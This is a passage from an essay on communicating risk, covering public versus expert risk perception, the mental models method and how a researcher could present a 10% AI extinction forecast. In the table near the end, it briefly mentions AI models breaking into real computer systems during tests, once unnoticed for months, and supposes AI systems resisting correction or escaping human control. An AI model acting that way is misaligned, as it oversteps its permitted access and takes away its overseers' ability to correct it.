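All three answer choices in the rain study were frequencies, so a person who thought that "30%" expressed the forecaster's confidence had no matching answer to choose. A few people said in their own words that three out of ten meteorologists believed it would rain. Their confusion was understandable, because the Dutch weather service's website said that a higher percentage meant the meteorologist was more certain of rain, then explained the percentages partly by how many regions would get rain.

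Kerr and colleagues came closer in a second experiment, with 2,309 people in Britain. Some read an estimate of how many people had died of COVID-19 each day in the past week, about 555, and others read a forecast for the coming week, about 591. When the text gave no range, people thought the forecast slightly more uncertain than the estimate (3.99 against 3.72 on the seven-point scale), but they trusted it no less. However, both figures were estimates of a number of deaths, and officials could later compare the forecast with what happened, so the experiment didn't test how people respond to a credence in a one-off event.

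Van der Bles and colleagues mention psychological research suggesting that people intuitively distinguish chance from ignorance. Spiegelhalter illustrates the difference with a coin, whose result is a matter of chance before it lands and of ignorance once it has landed but is still hidden. But a person can have a degree of belief about either kind of uncertainty, so someone who understands this distinction might still mistake a forecaster's opinion for a frequency counted from past cases.

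A researcher could test this by giving people both of the spokesman's 3% figures and asking how much one new piece of evidence should change each. If the fleet has 10,000 cars, finding one more faulty car should hardly change the first figure. One surprising discovery about whether people can control advanced AI could reasonably change the second a lot. A listener who expected both figures to be equally stable would probably be treating the forecasters' opinion as a measurement. The researcher could mark the answers right or wrong without knowing the chance of extinction.

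## What experts should tell a lay audience

If listeners can mistake a forecaster's opinion for a count of past cases, she should tell them which she is giving. What else she should say depends on her role. The taxi company's engineer might see her job as correcting the councillors' mistakes, giving them what they need to make up their own minds, or working out a decision with them and the residents. All three views have defenders, mostly from disputes about chemicals, waste and nuclear power.

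### Correcting mistakes

In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared its experts' worries with the public's. *The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2001) reports that the public's top five health concerns included radioactive waste, nuclear accidents and hazardous waste sites, none of which the experts rated "high". The public ranked indoor radon and indoor air pollution lowest, and the experts rated both "high". The EPA was concerned that its policies and budget seemed to follow the public's worries.

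Stephen Breyer, who joined the US Supreme Court in 1994, thought that priorities like these led to avoidable deaths. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), he argued that the public overestimates certain risks, Congress reacts with strict but haphazard laws, and gaps in the science make regulators' decisions look arbitrary, which frightens the public further. Zubler's (1994) review of the book repeats some of Breyer's examples. A rule about fires in aircraft cabins cost about $100,000 for each life it saved, while a rule about hazardous waste cost $4.2 billion per life. Regulators designed one set of sewage rules to save a life every five years, but the rules encouraged burning waste, which would have caused two extra cancer deaths a year, ten times as many as the rules would have prevented.

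Breyer had little hope that anyone could teach the public to judge small risks better. He proposed a small, prestigious group of civil servants, with experience in several agencies and some protection from politics, to set priorities across the government. In *An Expanded Version of OIRA Can Ensure Democratic Accountability*, Pierce (2023) wants to build such a body out of the White House office that reviews regulations.

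Sunstein mostly agrees with Breyer, because he thinks many public fears come from seeing only half of a choice. His example is parents in New York who demanded that schools remove asbestos, although experts thought the danger was small. When the work closed the schools for weeks, the parents turned against it. Sunstein concludes that "actual risk rather than perceived risk" should usually guide policy, and that policy should respond to people's values, not their errors.

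The best argument for this view is that people die from the risks a government neglects. Money that saves one life at a waste site might have saved thousands elsewhere. But as Fischhoff (1995) points out in *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged*, such comparisons mean little if nobody can move the money from one programme to the other.

In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) object that people tend to form beliefs about risk that fit their idea of a good society. If this is right, a government that leaves risks to cost-benefit analysts removes some errors from the law but also cuts it off from what citizens value. They admit that this separation could be the best defence of Sunstein's programme, because it would keep a bitter cultural conflict out of the law. But in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, their reply to Sunstein, Kahan and Slovic (2006) maintain that a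 commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing what the public thinks.

Before trying to correct a fear, an expert should find out whether it rests on an error. The New York parents changed their minds when they learned what removing the asbestos would involve, so their demand doesn't seem to have expressed a deep commitment. A resident who accepts the company's crash figures and still objects to the taxis has a different kind of objection.

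An expert also needs to know the right answer before correcting anyone. Sunstein's "actual risk" is, in the EPA's case, the risk as assessed by its experts, and experts can miss things. Hansson imagines 1,000 people exposed to a chemical that raises their rate of lung cancer from 10% to 10.5%, or about five extra cases. But the number of cases in a group this size typically varies by nine or ten through chance alone, so a study of the group would probably miss the increase. A scientist could then accurately tell these people that the study had found no danger, but they would be wrong to conclude that the chemical was safe.

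Experts don't agree even roughly on the risk of human extinction from AI. In his review of *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, Williams quotes an observer who said that Breyer's solution to most problems was "a room full of people as smart as he is". The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament brought clever people together for months, and they still disagreed at the end.

### Supplying what people need in order to decide

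Breyer thought that people who read a medicine's label want to be told what to do, not how likely the drug is to harm them. Zubler answers that people take medicines for different purposes and feel differently about risk, so the same advice won't suit everyone. On Zubler's view, experts should supply the facts that help people choose, and leave the choice to them.

An expert doesn't have to supply every fact. Fischhoff describes a study by Merz of an operation on an artery in the neck. Merz calculated how much learning about each possible side effect would matter to a rational patient's decision, and only a few of the many made any practical difference. Doctors shouldn't hide the others, but their first duty is to make sure patients understand those few.

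Merz's approach works for someone who is only waiting for a few numbers. Often people would rather know how a danger works, so that they can do something about it or follow the public debate. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, who developed the "mental models" method for such cases, sum up its aim in *Our Mental Models Approach*, a chapter of their 2002 book. A message should concentrate on what people need to know and don't already know. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff (2023), in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, set out the method in five steps:

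1. Ask members of the audience what they want and what they could do, then ask scientists what they know that bears on those choices.
2. Draw the scientists' knowledge as a diagram, with an arrow from each factor to whatever it helps to predict. In a diagram about COVID-19, an arrow would run from a person's age to severe illness.
3. Interview members of the audience about the topics in the diagram, using open questions, and note how they describe things in their own words.
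4. Compare their beliefs with the diagram. If they know something the scientists missed, add it. If they are missing something or have it wrong, the message should cover it.
5. Write a draft, ask people from the audience to say what they are thinking as they read it, and revise it until they understand it as intended.

When researchers did this for radon, they found that people didn't realize the gas is easy to get rid of. They thought it would contaminate a house for good, like toxic waste. A leaflet that gave only the probability of lung cancer would have left out what these people most needed to know. In Kenya, experts couldn't see why farmers refused to dip poultry carcasses in a disinfectant that would reduce food poisoning. The experts learned from the interviews that customers were afraid of the disinfectant and didn't want to buy the meat.

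The engineer could use the same method for the taxis. If she finds that many cyclists wrongly think a taxi has seen them whenever it slows down, correcting that belief could prevent more injuries than telling them the crash rate.

The method is plausible, but researchers have seldom tested whether its messages are better than others. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication* found over 100 papers that used it, but only 12 that compared the resulting message with another. All 12 reported some benefit, usually in what people knew, but only five assigned people to the messages at random.

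The method also assumes that the experts' diagram is more accurate than the public's beliefs. That is reasonable for radon, but the experts in Field's survey who saw AI as a tool would draw a very different diagram from those who saw it as an agent. An expert who showed the public only her own group's diagram would again be correcting people, even though experts don't agree on the answer. She could show both diagrams and say which she believes. She would also have to ask what her listeners can do with the information, since a homeowner can have radon removed but can do little about extinction except vote, campaign or perhaps change career.

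### Deciding together

Kunreuther and Slovic want the public to take part in assessing risks as well as in deciding what to do about them. They doubt that technical analysis can settle conflicts over values or remove distrust, and they think more science may make such conflicts worse.

The main example is waste facilities. In the 1980s, local opposition helped block most proposals for hazardous-waste facilities in the United States, and 28 of the 34 solid-waste incinerators proposed for California fell through or stalled. Some states tried to force facilities through by taking the decision away from local governments. This often backfired because opponents could still go to court and politicians who feared losing their seats changed the policy.

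A national workshop then drew up guidelines for a different approach. Residents assess a facility's advantages and disadvantages for themselves and negotiate the terms on which they would accept it. Regular inspections and fines for breaking the standards help them trust the operator to keep to those terms. Any community can still refuse the facility. Kunreuther and Slovic report that these principles seem to have helped a number of projects succeed, though they don't say how many. They don't expect participation to fix the problems of risk management quickly.

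Participation can also improve the information experts have. Fischhoff observes that people's exposure to a chemical depends on where they go, what they eat and how long they shower, which they may know better than any analyst. Residents could tell the engineer that children cycle to school along a pavement her maps show as empty.

Sunstein doubts that broad participation will help. He thinks bad news makes a stronger impression than good news, so people who take part in technical decisions may become more afraid. A meeting can choose which streets the taxis may use, but a vote can't settle how often they crash. If a town refuses a waste facility, the waste still exists and may end up in a town that is less able to refuse.

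Extinction risk is harder still, because a town can't opt out of it the way it can refuse an incinerator. People would have to decide through national governments and treaties, so a single citizen would have far less influence than a resident negotiating over an incinerator.

### Which task suits which dispute

The dispute over the taxis involves all three tasks. If a councillor thinks the cars injure more people per mile than human drivers do, and the records show the opposite, the engineer should correct her. If the council asks whether the next update will cause a fatal crash, nobody knows, so the engineer should give her estimate, the evidence behind it and what would change it. If the residents object to sharing their streets with the cars without being asked, the council has to negotiate with them, and the engineer can help by explaining how each option would affect the number of crashes.

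Experts can do harm by choosing the wrong task. An engineer who "corrects" a resident's wish for a say will insult her, and one who puts a known crash rate to a vote will waste everybody's time. Fischhoff describes the history of risk communication as a series of hopes that began "All we have to do is", from getting the numbers right to making the public partners and, finally, "All of the above".

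Claims about the danger of human extinction from AI combine a contested forecast with a dispute about values. Experts can correct some factual errors, such as the claim that an AI model has never broken into a real computer system, but they can't correct someone's estimate of the probability of extinction in the same way.

### Whether a government can act on an expert's credence

Forecasts of extinction matter most when a government uses them to justify restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* doesn't object to researchers and companies making such forecasts, but it argues that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Suppose a government bans companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify. A woman loses the model her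 business depends on and asks the minister why. Telling her that some experts put the risk of extinction at 10% isn't much of an answer if those experts can't explain how they reached the number.

This is a strong argument against treating a number as a justification by itself, but the government still has to judge how likely extinction is. A minister who rejects a ban because the danger is "too speculative" has made that judgement without saying how unlikely he thinks extinction is. Zubler similarly argues that every safety regulation implies a value for a life, whether or not economists state it.

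Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her views on AI techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example to show that people interpret the same number in wildly different ways. It also shows that a verbal description can hide the speaker's estimate of the risk. If Khan had said only that she was an optimist, most people would not have guessed that she thought catastrophe about as likely as rolling a six on a die.

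People threatened by a danger can also demand a justification. Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, and that only good reasons can override it. On his view, someone who exposes Ms Smith to a risk must be able to justify exposing her in particular, not just show that the risk is acceptable in general. If a government lets companies build an AI that might kill her, she can ask the minister why, just as the business owner can. The owner's loss is certain and hers may never happen, but the minister can't answer her without saying how likely he thinks her death is.

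Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worth having even if the danger is negligible, and one of their readers replied that they should also be worth having if it is high. Both sides can agree that forecasters should explain clearly how they reached their figures and what evidence they considered, as Narayanan and Kapoor ask.

### "There is a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity"

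News viewers may well take an estimate of AI risk for a fact about the world. The Cosmos Institute suggests that the average viewer does this when an investment strategist tells CNBC there is a 50/50 chance that AI will destroy humanity by mid-century.

Suppose an AI researcher called Ines believes the 10% figure, and a local radio station gives her two minutes. The right-hand column of the table shows what she could say.

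| What the listener needs to know | What Ines says |
|---|---|
| Which event, and by when | "I'm talking about AI killing every human being by 2100, if companies carry on much as they are now." |
| Whose judgement | "I'd put the chance at about 10%. That's my own judgement. Nobody can count past cases, because there aren't any." |
| On what evidence | "Companies are trying to build AI that is far more capable than people, and nobody has shown how to keep it under control. This year we learned that AI models had broken into real computer systems during tests, once without the company noticing for months. But nobody died, and that's a long way from extinction, so my evidence is weak." |
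| How far others differ | "Other people who have studied this say anything from well under 1% to over 90%." |
| What would change it | "If we found a reliable way to keep very capable AI under control, I'd go down to about 2%. If AI systems kept resisting correction in ordinary use, I'd go up to about 20%." |
| What is left for the listener | "How much we should give up to make this less likely isn't a scientific question. You can answer it as well as I can." |

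This takes her a little over a minute. The 2% and 20% are rough, but she calculated them. She thinks there is an 80% chance that AI becomes far more capable than people by 2100, a 25% chance that people then lose control of it, and a 50% chance that this kills everyone, which gives 10% (0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5). If the chance of losing control were 5%, the total would be 2%, and if it were 50%, the total would be 20%. She doesn't need to read this out, but if a listener asks where the 10% came from, she can go through the steps with him to find any he disagrees with.

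She also says that her evidence is weak, which the original sentence obscured. In the University of Stavanger podcast, Aven recommends giving the evidence itself as well as saying how strong it is. He says even uncertain numbers can be useful, as long as people understand what they mean.

### "Our cars are safer than human drivers"

The taxi company's spokesman has an easier job, because he has something to count. Instead of telling the council that the actual risk is small, he could say this (the figures are invented):

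"Last year our cars drove 20 million miles in three other cities, and 12 of their crashes injured somebody. We estimate that human drivers would have had about 60 such crashes on the same streets. We plan to drive 5 million miles a year here. If your streets are similar and our software works as well as it did last year, we would expect about three injury crashes a year, and human drivers would have about 15 over the same distance. We haven't driven far enough to tell you much about deaths."

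He can fairly call one of these figures an actual rate. The cars had 12 injury crashes in 20 million miles, or 0.6 per million miles. But he has to specify that this is the actual rate of injury crashes per mile, in those cities, last year.

The 60 is an estimate because, like Waymo's 82%, it depends on which human drivers the company chose for comparison.

The figure of three crashes a year is a forecast. Even if the spokesman is right about the streets and the software, chance could easily produce anywhere from zero to six crashes in a year, so a year with five wouldn't show that he had misled the council. Aven makes a similar point about airlines, which have about 0.1 to 0.5 deaths per million flights. Somebody still has to judge that past flights are a good guide to the next one, and that judgement is much safer for airlines than for taxis with new software.

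None of this tells the council whether to let the taxis drive past the primary school.

### Headlines, doubt and spin

A headline can include the most important parts of this, even if no newspaper will print all of it. "10% chance AI wipes out humanity" reads as a fact. Adding four words, "by 2100, researcher believes", makes clear that the number is one person's forecast and gives its date. The range of other estimates can go in the first paragraph. If an editor has room for only six words, "Researcher fears AI could end humanity" leaves out the number, so readers can't mistake it for a measurement.

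A campaigner might complain that Ines sounds as if she doubts the danger. Fischhoff warns that people who are used to confident experts may mistake an honest statement of uncertainty for evasion, or conclude that one scientist's guess is as good as another's. In 1995 he thought this was already happening with climate change, even though the estimates of the most and least worried scientists overlapped considerably.

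Ines can reduce this danger by saying exactly what she is unsure about. "I don't know whether it's 2% or 20%" is more informative than "it's very uncertain", and in experiments on official statistics, a range reduced trust less than a vague sentence did. She can also point out that weak evidence doesn't make the risk from AI small. An engineer who has barely inspected a bridge has little evidence either that it is safe or that it is unsafe. Some listeners may still worry less after hearing her than after hearing a bare "10%". If so, the bare number was persuasive partly because it seemed more solid than it was.

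Ines should be careful about saying that risk is subjective. A philosopher may mean only that every estimate involves judgement, but a listener may think it means the danger is imaginary. Even Kunreuther and Slovic, who deny that there is any such thing as "real risk", say that the dangers are real. Ines can avoid the word by saying, "Whether AI can kill us doesn't depend on what I think, but the 10% does." A philosopher who believes in objective probabilities could accept that too. A doctor's opinion that a lump is probably harmless is also a judgement, and few patients would ignore it for that reason, though they might reasonably ask for a second opinion.

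The most serious worry is that experts who want action will choose whichever wording helps their case. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% means a better than 99.6% chance that AI won't have wiped us out by 2100. It also means about 30 million deaths on average (0.0038 × 8 billion). Both statements are correct, but they will give listeners very different impressions. Comparisons with familiar risks are just as easy to choose for effect. Fischhoff recalls a guide to such comparisons for chemical plant managers that repeatedly warned them, in capital letters, that using its data this way could severely damage their credibility.

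An expert can do this without meaning to. Fischhoff says people may simply present things in the way that makes sense to them, and they have little reason to look for another way if listeners reach the conclusion they wanted. So Ines's sincerity isn't enough. She should give the figure both ways, say what policy she supports, and show her text to someone with a much lower p(doom) before she goes on air. She should rewrite it if he thinks a listener would believe somebody had measured the 10%, but she can leave it as it is if he merely disagrees with the number.
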